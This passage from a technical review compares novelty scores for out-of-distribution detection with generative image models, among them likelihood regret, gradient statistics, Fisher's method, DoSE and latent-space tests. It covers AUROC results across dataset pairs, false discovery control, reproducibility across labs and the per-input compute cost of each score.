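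The two losses on CIFAR-10 against SVHN are too small to matter. When Bergamin and colleagues trained five copies of the hierarchical VAE, Fisher's method averaged an AUROC of 0.884 with a standard deviation of 0.014, and the typicality test averaged 0.871. The Fashion-MNIST result for the hierarchical VAE needs more caution, because the paper's table lists a typicality AUROC of 0.488 and its appendix lists 0.834. Five retrained copies averaged 0.506, which supports the table's figure.

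For both PixelCNN++ models trained on CIFAR-10, the plain gradient norm separates SVHN better than Fisher's method does. But the norm fails for a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, where Fisher's method reaches 0.991. Fisher's method is therefore the safer choice when the type of unfamiliar data isn't known in advance.

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Fisher's method has a higher AUROC than either of the tests it combines for all five models, but the gain is at most 0.011, and its AUROCs range only from 0.554 to 0.588. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, with portraits shrunk by bilinear interpolation, it does worse than the score statistic alone for every model. With the Glow trained with Adam, the AUROC drops from 0.585 to 0.482, below chance. The portraits' log-likelihoods tend to be closer to the CIFAR-10 average than those of CIFAR-10 images. Their typicality p-values are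 therefore often close to 1 and add almost nothing to $X^2$, while a CIFAR-10 image's p-value adds 2 on average.

Bergamin and colleagues also tested pairs of images from the same dataset, averaging the log-likelihoods and gradients over each pair before computing the statistics.

| Test | Model | Better single statistic | Fisher's method | DoSE, same statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, with dropout | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
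| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, without dropout | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Glow, RMSProp | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.720 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Glow, Adam | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.974 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Hierarchical VAE | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, own training | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.705 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, public checkpoint | 0.772 | 0.823 | 0.785 |
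| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow, RMSProp | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow, Adam | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.913 |

Adding a second image helps much more than adding a second test. For the two Glows on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, a second image raises the AUROC of the typicality test alone from about 0.86 to 0.95, while combining the tests adds only 0.004. CIFAR-100 remains hard, with AUROCs between 0.553 and 0.622 for Fisher's method.

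Fisher's method and DoSE with its original, model-specific statistics each scored higher in four of eight comparisons on Glow and the hierarchical VAE. On Glow, for instance, Fisher's method scored 0.861 to DoSE's 0.782 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but DoSE scored 0.957 to Fisher's 0.884 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

For the layer-wise gradient norms of a Glow, by contrast, Dauncey and colleagues got better results from log-densities than from two-sided p-values on all 20 dataset pairs. Nearly half of the mean gap came from ImageNet32 against GTSRB, and the gap on the other 19 pairs averaged 0.036. They suspect that log-densities are less affected by the correlation between neighbouring layers.

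The log-density also gives large deviations more weight than the p-value does. When a layer is three standard deviations from its mean, its contribution exceeds its average by 5.7 times its ordinary variation under the log-density and 4.9 times under the p-value. At 1.5 standard deviations, the figures are 0.9 and 1.0. Densities should therefore work better when a few layers are very unusual, and p-values when many layers are slightly unusual.

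### Controlling false discoveries

A threshold on the p-value limits the share of familiar inputs that a detector flags, but not the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar. A 5% threshold flags about 50 of the 990 familiar ones, so even if it also catches all 10 unfamiliar inputs, about five in six flags are false. The expected share of flags that are false is called the false discovery rate.

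The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate below a chosen level $\alpha$ when the p-values are valid and independent:

1. Sort the p-values of all $m$ inputs from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $i$ whose p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$.
3. Flag the inputs from rank 1 to rank $i$.

For five inputs with p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.65 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags the first three inputs.

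Bergamin and colleagues applied it to the combined p-values on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar test images. With a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, the share of familiar images flagged stayed below $\alpha$, and at low values of $\alpha$ the procedure also missed few unfamiliar images. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the procedure worked only for $\alpha$ above 0.2. Below that, it flagged just five images, all of them familiar, although the share of familiar images flagged, which is the quantity they plot, was still tiny.

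The p-values of 0 probably explain these five flags, because the procedure flags such inputs at any $\alpha$. Bergamin and colleagues held out 3,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and tested on the other 7,000. On average, 2.3 of those 7,000 should exceed every held-out image on a given statistic, or between four and five over both statistics. The corrected p-values would probably have removed these flags, but they would not have made the SVHN images easier to find.

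Researchers also apply multiple testing to classifiers. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush et al., 2022) combines p-values from a classifier's layers while keeping the false-alarm rate fixed. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh et al., 2023) defines unfamiliar data in terms of both the model and the input distribution.

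### Testing the latent vector of a continuous flow

Bomatter and colleagues compute p-values from the latent vector, without using the likelihood. A perfect continuous flow would map familiar images to standard normal noise. The 3,072 values in the latent vector of a 32 × 32 colour image would then be independent draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, so a single image would provide a large enough sample to test whether they follow it.

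Their method, Signal in the Noise, uses two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the latent values with a standard normal distribution. Sort the $D$ values from smallest to largest, and let $u_i$ be the probability that a standard normal draw falls below the $i$-th value. The statistic is then

$$A^2 = -D - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big[(2i-1)\ln u_i + (2D+1-2i)\ln(1-u_i)\Big]$$

It averages about 1 for Gaussian noise and rises if the values have the wrong mean, variance or shape. In the 1,000-dimensional example, where the input can serve as its own latent vector, the statistic is about 386 for both the origin and a single input with all coordinates positive. It therefore detects both of Bergamin and colleagues' cases without a second input.

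The Anderson–Darling statistic ignores the order of the values, so it cannot detect a pattern if the values forming it are normally distributed. The second statistic detects some of these patterns. It is the standard deviation of the latent vector's power spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency, divided by the spectrum's mean. The ratio is 1 for independent Gaussian noise and larger when neighbouring values are correlated.

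Bomatter and colleagues convert both statistics to quantiles on held-out images and take the larger one, which is the same as taking the smaller p-value. For the earlier p-values of 0.04 and 0.10, this rule gives a combined p-value of 0.078 if the tests are independent, compared with 0.026 from Fisher's method. For 0.04 and 0.90, it also gives 0.078, while Fisher's method gives 0.16. A large p-value from one test therefore doesn't weaken the evidence from the other, but two moderately small p-values don't reinforce each other.

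The table compares their AUROCs with those of DoSE, which they ran with its three original statistics on the same flows.

| Test | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.776 | 0.986 |

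Part of the gain comes from how the statistics are combined. Replacing the larger quantile with a sum of KDE log-densities lowered the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915 on SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 on CelebA. DoSE can't use the larger quantile directly because its statistics can be unusual in either direction.

They also tested 19 kinds of corruption applied to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, fog and compression. Signal in the Noise averaged 0.85, against 0.78 for DoSE and 0.69 for the typicality test. Relative to the others, it did best on JPEG compression, with 0.97 against DoSE's 0.65, and worst on reduced contrast, with 0.60 against 0.70. Whether a detector should flag a compressed photograph of a car depends on the application.

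Bomatter and colleagues claim "strict" control of false positives. To calibrate the method, they estimate the quantiles on one half of the held-out images and the distribution of the larger quantile on the other half, and then set the threshold for a chosen rate $\alpha$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

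where $n$ is the number of held-out images. For $n = 5{,}000$, the size of their CIFAR-10 validation set, and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 14.6 percentage points. A 5% threshold would thus come with a guarantee of only 19.6%. Most of that margin is unnecessary. Once the first half has fixed the quantiles, the larger quantile is just another statistic, and only the second half's sampling error affects the threshold. Apart from ties, the last term is enough, and it is 2.7 points.

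The calibrated false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 test images was close to the chosen one. A formula that assumes independent tests did nearly as well, but it became far too conservative when the Anderson–Darling statistic was paired with another test of normality. Calibration on the second half of the held-out images still worked in that case. It would also protect Fisher's method from dependence between its tests. Calibration works even with a poor flow, although a poor flow will miss more unfamiliar images.

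The method fails most clearly on familiar images with large areas of plain background. The flow doesn't turn these areas into Gaussian noise, so the Anderson–Darling statistic flags them, and some CIFAR-10 images rank among the most novel in the test against SVHN. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the flow's network architecture is the cause.

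## How reliably each score corrects the likelihood

Each family of scores corrects the likelihood's best-known failures in its inventors' experiments. The families are harder to compare with each other because each research group trained its own models, prepared its own images and measured its own baseline. The table below therefore pairs each score with the raw likelihood of the same model. In a cell such as "0.193 → 0.875", the first number is the likelihood's AUROC and the second is the score's.

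Xiao and colleagues measured regret on VAEs, refitting the whole encoder. Bergamin and colleagues used Glow models trained with RMSProp to compute the diagonal score statistic and to combine it with the typicality test by Fisher's method. Dauncey and colleagues computed layer-wise gradient norms on their own Glow models but gave no AUROC for the raw likelihood, so their cells in the table contain one number. Morningstar and colleagues ran DoSE on Glow for colour images and on a VAE for Fashion-MNIST, and the table shows the KDE version.

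| Type of pair | Test | Regret, VAE | Diagonal score statistic, Glow | Fisher's method, Glow | Layer-wise norms, Glow | DoSE, Glow or VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.193 → 0.875 | 0.063 → 0.794 | 0.063 → 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.064 → 0.973 |
| Inverted | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.201 → 0.988 | 0.197 → 0.911 | 0.197 → 0.860 | 0.819 | 0.931 → 0.998 |
| Close | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.489 → 0.582 | 0.521 → 0.580 | 0.521 → 0.584 | – | 0.520 → 0.569 |
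| Close | CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.494 → 0.691 | – | – | – | – |
| Reversed | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.982 → 0.924 (unconfirmed) | 0.992 → 0.982 | 0.992 → 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.990 → 0.988 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10 against noise | 1 → 0.994 | – | – | – | 1 → 1 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10 against constant images | 0.258 → 0.974 | – | – | – | – |

The layer-wise result on Fashion-MNIST comes from a variant that fits a one-class SVM, rather than normal distributions, to the gradient norms. The same variant reached 0.979 with a PixelCNN, so the result depends heavily on the choice of model.

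All five scores rank SVHN and MNIST as more novel than the training data most of the time, but none separates close pairs of datasets well. The four scores with a CIFAR-100 result have AUROCs between 0.569 and 0.584. If the novelty scores of both datasets were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.58 would mean their averages were only 0.29 standard deviations apart. A threshold with 5% false alarms would then catch about 9% of the CIFAR-100 images.

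Of the four groups, only Xiao and colleagues tested constant images, although Glow gives these by far the highest likelihoods, more than 3 bits per dimension above CIFAR-10. DoSE and Fisher's method should flag them easily, because both check whether the log-likelihood is unusually high. It is hard to predict whether the gradient statistics alone would flag them.

### Different starting points

Of the two inverted pairs in the table, only CIFAR-10 against SVHN has a likelihood baseline on which the groups agree closely. Two groups measured it with a Glow and obtained 0.063 and 0.064. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the baseline ranges from 0.076 to 0.973, depending on the model.

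| Model trained on Fashion-MNIST | AUROC of the raw likelihood against MNIST |
|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, with dropout | 0.076 |
| PixelCNN++, without dropout | 0.105 |
| Glow, Adam | 0.122 |
| Glow, RMSProp | 0.197 |
| VAE with 100 latent dimensions | 0.201 |
| Hierarchical VAE, black-and-white images | 0.262 |
| Mixture of 50 Gaussians | 0.663 |
| VAE with 2 latent dimensions | 0.931 |
| Probabilistic PCA, 50 components | 0.973 |

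Xiao and colleagues measured the VAE with 100 latent dimensions, Morningstar and colleagues measured the one with 2, and Bergamin and colleagues measured the rest. Probabilistic PCA is a linear model that describes each image by the main directions in which the training images vary, plus noise.

Likelihood works best for this task in the models that can express the least detail. A plausible reason is that a decoder with two latent dimensions can produce little except clothing, so it reconstructs a digit badly and gives it a low likelihood. With 100 latent dimensions, a VAE reconstructs unfamiliar digits well. This would also explain why the rival scores fell when Morningstar and colleagues enlarged the latent vector.

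The two VAEs also model pixels differently. Xiao and colleagues' decoder gives a probability to each of the 256 brightness levels. Morningstar and colleagues used a logit-normal distribution, a bell curve squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, because many Fashion-MNIST pixels vary around the middle of the brightness range. Nobody has varied the decoder and the latent size separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

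That VAE's likelihood had no inversion, so DoSE's rise from 0.931 to 0.998 isn't evidence that it corrects one. Bergamin and colleagues provide better evidence, having run DoSE with its original statistics on models whose likelihoods do fail. It reached 0.957 on the Glow trained with Adam, where the likelihood scores 0.122, and 0.976 on the hierarchical VAE, where the likelihood scores 0.262. The 0.262 is slightly uncertain because an appendix table lists 0.065 for the same model, but five retrained copies averaged 0.249, which favours 0.262.

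The optimiser also affects the result. The two Glow models in the table differ by only 0.02 bits per dimension on test images, yet the typicality test scores 0.481 on the one trained with RMSProp and 0.699 on the one trained with Adam. A group that used only RMSProp would conclude that the test is useless on this pair.

Published figures for WAIC, the ensemble score from 2018, vary even more on this pair. Its inventors obtained 0.766, according to a comparison by Dauncey and colleagues. Ren and colleagues measured 0.221, and Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.950 on their VAEs. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Morningstar and colleagues report two different WAIC values, 0.143 in their table and 0.06 in their text, both far below chance. A claim that a new method beats WAIC therefore means very little unless the reader knows which models produced the WAIC figure.

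### Three ways to shrink a portrait

Among results from the same kind of model, groups disagree most on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. The single-image typicality test on Glow has an AUROC of 0.848 in Morningstar and colleagues' experiments but 0.368, which is worse than guessing, in Dauncey and colleagues' experiments.

Bergamin and colleagues found that image resizing was a likely cause. Researchers must shrink CelebA portraits from 218 × 178 pixels to 32 × 32 before a CIFAR-10 model can process them. Bilinear interpolation, the default in PyTorch, gives soft images, nearest-neighbour sampling gives sharp, jagged ones, and Lanczos interpolation falls between the two. The next table shows AUROCs for one Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10 with RMSProp, on the three versions of the portraits.

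| Novelty score | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.534 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Typicality test | 0.393 | 0.622 | 0.888 |
| Plain gradient norm | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.535 |
| Diagonal score statistic | 0.656 | 0.787 | 0.929 |
| Fisher's method | 0.540 | 0.742 | 0.939 |
| DoSE, same two statistics | 0.587 | 0.763 | 0.942 |

The typicality results for bilinear and nearest-neighbour images, 0.393 and 0.888, are close to the two conflicting figures. Bergamin and colleagues note that several earlier groups' likelihood results match their own bilinear results, while those of Morningstar and colleagues are closer to the nearest-neighbour ones. This evidence is circumstantial, since differences in the models could also contribute, but the size of the effect makes it convincing.

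Resizing also changes which method looks best. On soft portraits, the diagonal score statistic beats the raw likelihood by 0.12. On jagged ones, the best correction beats it by only 0.006, so a researcher who used nearest-neighbour sampling would see no failure that needed correcting. Because all three versions of the portraits show the same faces, a score whose AUROC moves from 0.393 to 0.888 must be responding largely to sharpness.

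The plain gradient norm behaves differently from the other scores. On a public PixelCNN++ checkpoint, its AUROC falls from 0.430 on soft portraits to 0.307 on jagged ones, while the likelihood's rises from 0.703 to 0.927. On the hierarchical VAE, the gradient norm's AUROC falls from 0.521 to 0.352. The gradient norm thus rates sharper images as less novel, the opposite of the likelihood.

Dauncey and colleagues ran the typicality test themselves, on the same models and images as their own method. This makes their comparison of the two methods fair, but only for their version of the portraits.

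### The cost on tests that the likelihood already passes

A detector's users don't know in advance whether an unfamiliar input will be simpler or more complex than the training data, so a correction that fixes the likelihood on simple images but breaks it on complex ones would only replace one failure with another. SVHN against CIFAR-10 tests for this, because the likelihood already separates these datasets almost perfectly.

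DoSE's KDE version loses almost no performance. The two older corrections in the same experiment do much worse, with WAIC dropping to 0.802 and the background-model ratio to 0.819. Regret also appears to lose more than DoSE's KDE version. If the unconfirmed figures in the first table are right, the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order rises from 1.8% to 7.6%.

Noise images provide firmer evidence about regret. Likelihood separates them perfectly for both of Xiao and colleagues' VAEs. Refitting the encoder barely lowers that performance, but refitting only the latent mean and variance lowers it by 0.078 on CIFAR-10 and 0.037 on Fashion-MNIST.

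Part of the loss is unavoidable for any test that flags both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar images follow a normal distribution and an unfamiliar image lies 2.4 standard deviations below the average. The low-likelihood rule ranks it wrongly only against the 0.8% of familiar images that lie even lower. The typicality test also ranks it wrongly against the 0.8% more than 2.4 standard deviations above the average, so its error doubles.

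Bergamin and colleagues' results on SVHN against CIFAR-10 fit this calculation well. Across their four models, the typicality test puts 2.0 to 2.5 times as many pairs in the wrong order as the raw likelihood does. For the Glow trained with RMSProp, the share rises from 0.8% to 1.7%.

Adding a second statistic can recover this loss. Fisher's method comes within 0.003 of the likelihood on both Glows and beats it on a PixelCNN++ (0.991 against 0.982). The plain gradient norm, which fails on this test for most models, can also do badly on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. For a Glow trained with Adam, it reaches only 0.651 there, compared with 0.9999 for the likelihood and 0.999 for the diagonal score statistic.

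CelebA is a harder test of this kind. Bergamin and colleagues trained five copies of their hierarchical VAE on CIFAR-10, and the raw likelihood detected CelebA portraits with a mean AUROC of 0.900. Every alternative did worse: 0.851 for Fisher's method, 0.825 for DoSE with the same two statistics, 0.820 for the typicality test and 0.757 for the diagonal score statistic. The corrections therefore do little harm when the likelihood is nearly perfect, but can lower AUROC by 0.05 to 0.14 when it is merely good.

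### Why no score can pass every test

In 2021 Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath proved that no test that judges one input at a time works against every possible unfamiliar distribution. Xiao and colleagues' claim that likelihood regret achieves "good performance without any failure case" therefore cannot hold in general.

A short argument shows why. Let $p$ be the density of the familiar data and $q$ the density of some unfamiliar data, with $q(x) \le 2p(x)$ everywhere. Define a mirror image of $q$ by

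$$q'(x) = 2p(x) - q(x)$$

This function is never negative and integrates to $2 - 1 = 1$, so it is also a probability density. Now take any novelty score, and let $r(x)$ be the probability that a random familiar input has a lower score than $x$, with ties counting half. The AUROC against $q$ is the average of $r$ over $q$, that is, $\int q(x)\,r(x)\,dx$. Against $p$ itself this average is 0.5, because two familiar inputs are equally likely to be in either order. Therefore

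$$\mathrm{AUROC}(q') = 2 \times 0.5 - \mathrm{AUROC}(q) = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}(q)$$

Any score that beats chance on $q$ falls below chance on $q'$ by the same amount. For example, if half of the familiar images show animals and half show vehicles, $q$ could be a stream of only animals, and its mirror image $q'$ would be a stream of only vehicles. A novelty score with an AUROC of 0.6 on the animals must have an AUROC of 0.4 on the vehicles.

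This argument, like Jaziri and colleagues' construction, applies to combinations of statistics as well as single ones. Bergamin and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to combine tests, since different tests fail on different data. They acknowledge that the combined test's power still depends on the unfamiliar data, and they present its better performance as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

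The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because every image in the stream of vehicles is an ordinary familiar image that nobody would want a detector to flag. Dauncey and colleagues therefore narrow the task to unfamiliar data that differ in meaning from the training data. If the unfamiliar inputs never overlap with the familiar ones, the theorem no longer applies, and a detector that flags every input where the true density is zero would in principle be perfect. Zhang and colleagues accordingly blame the failures of real models mainly on errors in the models' estimated densities.

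The theorem also concerns one input at a time. A run of 20 animals gives a detector good evidence that something has changed, because an even mixture would produce such a run about once in a million attempts. Bergamin and colleagues and Dauncey and colleagues obtained much higher AUROCs with pairs and groups of five, which is consistent with this.

A claim that a score has no failure case covers only the datasets the researchers tried. Regret's AUROC of 0.582 on CIFAR-100 is a failure by any practical standard, and its 0.691 on LSUN is close to failure. Dauncey and colleagues warn that researchers can get misleadingly high results by reporting selected datasets or tuning a method to them. They therefore tested all 20 pairs of their five datasets, but those datasets contain only photographs, faces, house numbers and traffic signs.

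### Whether the datasets differ in content

Limiting the task to detecting data with a different meaning works only if the two datasets have distinct meanings, and some standard pairs don't. Dauncey and colleagues make a strong objection that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 are such a pair. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog, and dogs are one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. If a fifth of the ImageNet32 images showed the kinds of object found in CIFAR-10, a detector that classified content perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90, because it would do no better than chance on that fifth.

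On this pair, Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.914 and 0.930 for DoSE's two versions. If the overlap is one-fifth, both results are better than perfect knowledge of content would allow, so some of DoSE's success would have to come from other differences between the files. The two datasets have different histories, and the CelebA experiment shows how much the shrinking method alone can contribute.

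CIFAR-100 allows a cleaner comparison because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, and their class labels do not overlap. On this pair, every score in the first table is below 0.59. The scores thus work well where the files differ in origin and poorly where only the subject differs. This doesn't prove that they detect origin, because CIFAR-100's subjects are also closer to CIFAR-10's than house numbers are.

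Mirrored portraits are the opposite case, because the content stays the same while the file changes. Using a Glow trained on CelebA, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.600 for the raw likelihood and 0.945 for DoSE on left-right mirrored faces. Most users would count these detections as false alarms. On mirrored CIFAR-10 photographs, DoSE was close to chance. The portraits may have a consistent left-right asymmetry that mirroring reverses, such as a trace of cropping or compression, but they do not investigate the cause.

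A detector of technical differences can still be useful. A hospital may want to know that a scanner's settings have changed, even if the patients are the same. But the benchmark AUROC doesn't show whether the detector would also flag a new disease in scans from the usual machine.

### Independent reruns

DoSE has the clearest record because two other groups ran it with its original statistics on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table below gives the AUROCs. The first row is from the original experiment, the next two are from Bergamin and colleagues, and the last is from Bomatter and colleagues (2026).

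| Model | Raw likelihood | Typicality test | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, original experiment | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Glow, Adam | 0.063 | 0.862 | 0.782 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.064 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Continuous flow | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 |

Neither rerun came close to the original 0.973. The two Glows' likelihood and typicality results in the first two rows agree almost exactly, so their total log-likelihoods behave alike. The discrepancy must come from the separate latent and volume terms that DoSE adds and the densities fitted to them. In the rerun on Glow, DoSE does worse than the typicality test, the reverse of the original finding.

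Memorisation is one possible explanation, though no experiment has tested it. A Glow model trained without Morningstar and colleagues' penalty on large weights could match the likelihood on test images and still give DoSE misleading densities.

Morningstar and colleagues trained five models and found that all five runs of DoSE beat all five runs of every competitor on the hard pairs. They calculate a probability of 0.003 that this would happen by chance. That calculation accounts for randomness in training but not for differences in code, optimiser and data preparation between laboratories, which the table suggests cause more variation. The original result did hold up in another laboratory. With Bergamin and colleagues' Glow, DoSE scored 0.570 on CIFAR-100 and 0.966 on CelebA, against 0.569 and 0.976 in the original.

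Gradient scores vary between checkpoints of the same model as well as between groups. Bergamin and colleagues tested two checkpoints of the Glow trained with RMSProp, and the typicality test changed only from 0.865 to 0.853 between them. Fisher's method and a DoSE built on the typicality and score statistics both depend on the gradient, so they fell further, from 0.868 to 0.828 and from 0.851 to 0.782 respectively.

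When Montazeran and Köthe reran the layer-wise method on fully trained Glows in 2025, their results were moderately worse than the original ones, by 0.056 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and by 0.042 on the reversed pair. The contradiction between the two groups' results on ImageNet32 against CelebA remains unexplained.

Dauncey and colleagues did not run the rival gradient methods and do not claim to outperform them. Their results for VAEs on groups of five images are also unusable, because the appendix table repeats the diffusion models' figures exactly, evidently through a copying error.

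Fewer independent studies have tested regret. The 2021 work on de-biasing VAE likelihoods used it as a baseline, but the 2025 and 2026 studies reran only DoSE and the layer-wise norms. Xiao and colleagues also tested regret on Glow and PixelCNN, with AUROCs near 0.89 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. These results agree with their VAE result but come from the same laboratory.

Almost all of this evidence comes from images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Image classification commonly uses 224 × 224 photographs, which have 49 times as many values, and there seems to be no independent rerun of the three families at that size. The only evidence beyond small images comes from a few separate studies, which applied regret to bacterial DNA and medical scans, and DoSE's density step to recordings of simulated robots.

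The scores appear to be untested on text and language models. Dauncey and colleagues list language models among the experiments to do next. The gradient scores would be easy to define for a language model, since its likelihood is differentiable, but texts vary in length, unlike fixed-size images. A 500-word text has roughly five times the negative log-likelihood of a 100-word text, so a typicality test on the total would flag unusual lengths. Dividing by length removes most of that effect, but if words contributed independently, the average for a 100-word text would still vary about 2.2 times as widely as the average for a 500-word text, and a single threshold would raise more false alarms on short texts. Researchers would have to fit the familiar distribution separately for different lengths before the AUROCs on images could serve as a guide.

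## What each score costs per input

On a flow, DoSE takes one forward pass through the network per input, the same as the raw likelihood. Gradient statistics add one backward pass to compute derivatives, and that pass takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass. Likelihood regret takes hundreds of passes.

The table separates the work done once from the work repeated for every input. Its entries are based on 50,000 training images and, for the gradient statistics, the 44-million-parameter Glow model from Dauncey and colleagues. $K$ is the number of latent samples in the importance-weighted bound.

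| Novelty score | One-off set-up after training | Passes per input | Extra numbers stored | Can inputs share a batch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood, Glow | None | 1 forward | None | Yes |
| Regret, encoder refit | None | 100 forward and 100 backward through the VAE, plus two estimates with $K$ samples | A temporary encoder copy, about 1.5 million weights | Only with one encoder copy per input |
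| Regret, mean and variance refit | None | 300 forward and 300 backward through the decoder, plus two estimates with $K$ samples | 200, temporarily | Yes |
| Plain gradient norm | None | 1 forward, 1 backward | None | Only with per-example gradients |
| Diagonal score statistic | 1 forward and 1 backward per training image | 1 forward, 1 backward | 44 million (176 MB) | Only with per-example gradients |
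| Layer-wise norms | 1 forward and 1 backward per held-out image | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2,706 | Only with per-example gradients |
| DoSE, Glow | 1 forward per training image | 1 forward | 150,000 | Yes |
| DoSE, VAE | 1 encoder and 16 decoder passes per training image | 1 encoder, 16 decoder | 250,000 | Yes |

Fisher's method takes almost the same compute as the diagonal score statistic, because the forward pass already gives the log-likelihood for the typicality test and the p-values require only two sorted lists of held-out values.

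### Refitting one image at a time

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that regret is slower than competing scores but consider the extra time acceptable. They report an average of less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as one importance-weighted estimate. These figures are inconsistent, because regret requires two such estimates as well as the refit. The 0.3 seconds may cover only the refit, in which case the whole computation takes about 0.9 seconds. Scoring 10,000 images would then take two and a half hours instead of 50 minutes. They don't state the hardware or the value of $K$, so the timing is only a rough guide.

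Multiplication counts from the architecture of their CIFAR-10 VAE allow a firmer comparison. The decoder does about 92% of the multiplications in a forward pass, because its last layer outputs 256 probabilities for each of three colours at every pixel. Measured in multiplications, refitting the encoder for 100 steps equals about 200 forward passes through the whole VAE. Refitting only the mean and variance for 300 steps equals about 550, since every step still runs the decoder. With $K = 100$, the two likelihood estimates together would take almost as many multiplications as the encoder refit.

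Refitting the mean and variance is the slower of the two for a single image, but it is much easier to run in batches. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 images, each with its own mean and variance, and the software maximises the sum of their ELBOs. Each image's mean and variance affect only its own term, so their gradient is the same as if the image were alone. Adam also updates each number separately, so the batch needs the same 300 steps as a single image. The decoder's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations, must use averages stored during training, or the images would influence one another.

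Refitting the encoder doesn't work this way, because all images in an ordinary batch share its weights. A step on the summed ELBO would fit the encoder to the whole batch, so an image's regret would depend on which other images were in it. Each image therefore needs its own copy of the encoder. In the CIFAR-10 VAE, a copy has about 1.5 million weights, and Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, for a total of about 18 MB per image. For a batch of 100 images, the refitted parameters and their averages take 1.8 GB, compared with 0.24 MB when only the means and variances are refitted.

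Refitting the encoder for 100,000 test images takes 10 million single-image forward and backward passes, as many as Xiao and colleagues used to train the CIFAR-10 VAE for 200 epochs on 50,000 images. The background-model ratio instead requires a second training run at the start and then only two likelihood estimates per image. It takes fewer total passes than regret after about 100,000 images, or about 300,000 if someone trains background models at three corruption rates, as Xiao and colleagues did.

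### Gradients that a batch adds together

Gradient statistics have the same problem as encoder refits, because all images share the model's parameters. Ordinary backpropagation on a batch returns the gradient of the summed log-likelihood, which doesn't determine the individual gradients. For example, if two images have gradients $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$, the sum is zero, although each gradient has a length of about 3.2.

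Bergamin and colleagues computed gradients one image at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor built for parallel work. As a faster alternative, they recommend BackPACK, a software library that computes a separate gradient for each image in a batch. Memory then becomes the limit, since each gradient of the large Glow model takes up 176 MB, so a batch of 64 images needs about 11 GB.

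The plain norm and the layer-wise method need only the length of each gradient, and for fully connected layers there is a shortcut, which Ian Goodfellow described in 2015. One image's gradient is the outer product $h\delta^T$ of the layer's input and output gradient, which EK-FAC also uses, so its squared length is

$$\|h\delta^T\|^2 = \|h\|^2\,\|\delta\|^2$$

An ordinary backward pass already computes $h$ and $\delta$ for every image in the batch. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shortcut takes about 1,000 multiplications per image and avoids forming the gradient's 262,144 entries. The diagonal score statistic can't use this shortcut because it divides each squared entry by a different number. Convolutional layers are also harder because they apply the same weights at many positions, which makes the gradient a sum of outer products. Bergamin and colleagues note that such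 efficient methods work only for simple fully connected or convolutional networks.

Scoring images in groups avoids the problem. For a group of five images, Dauncey and colleagues need only the gradient of the summed log-likelihood, which ordinary backpropagation computes in one backward pass over the batch.

The diagonal Fisher matrix requires a gradient for each training image before detection can start. At 0.1 seconds per image, 50,000 gradients would take about 83 minutes. Bergamin and colleagues keep running averages, so they store only one gradient at a time. Using a PixelCNN's own samples instead of training images would be far slower, because without caching the model needs 1,024 forward passes to generate one 32 × 32 image, or about 51 million passes for 50,000 samples.

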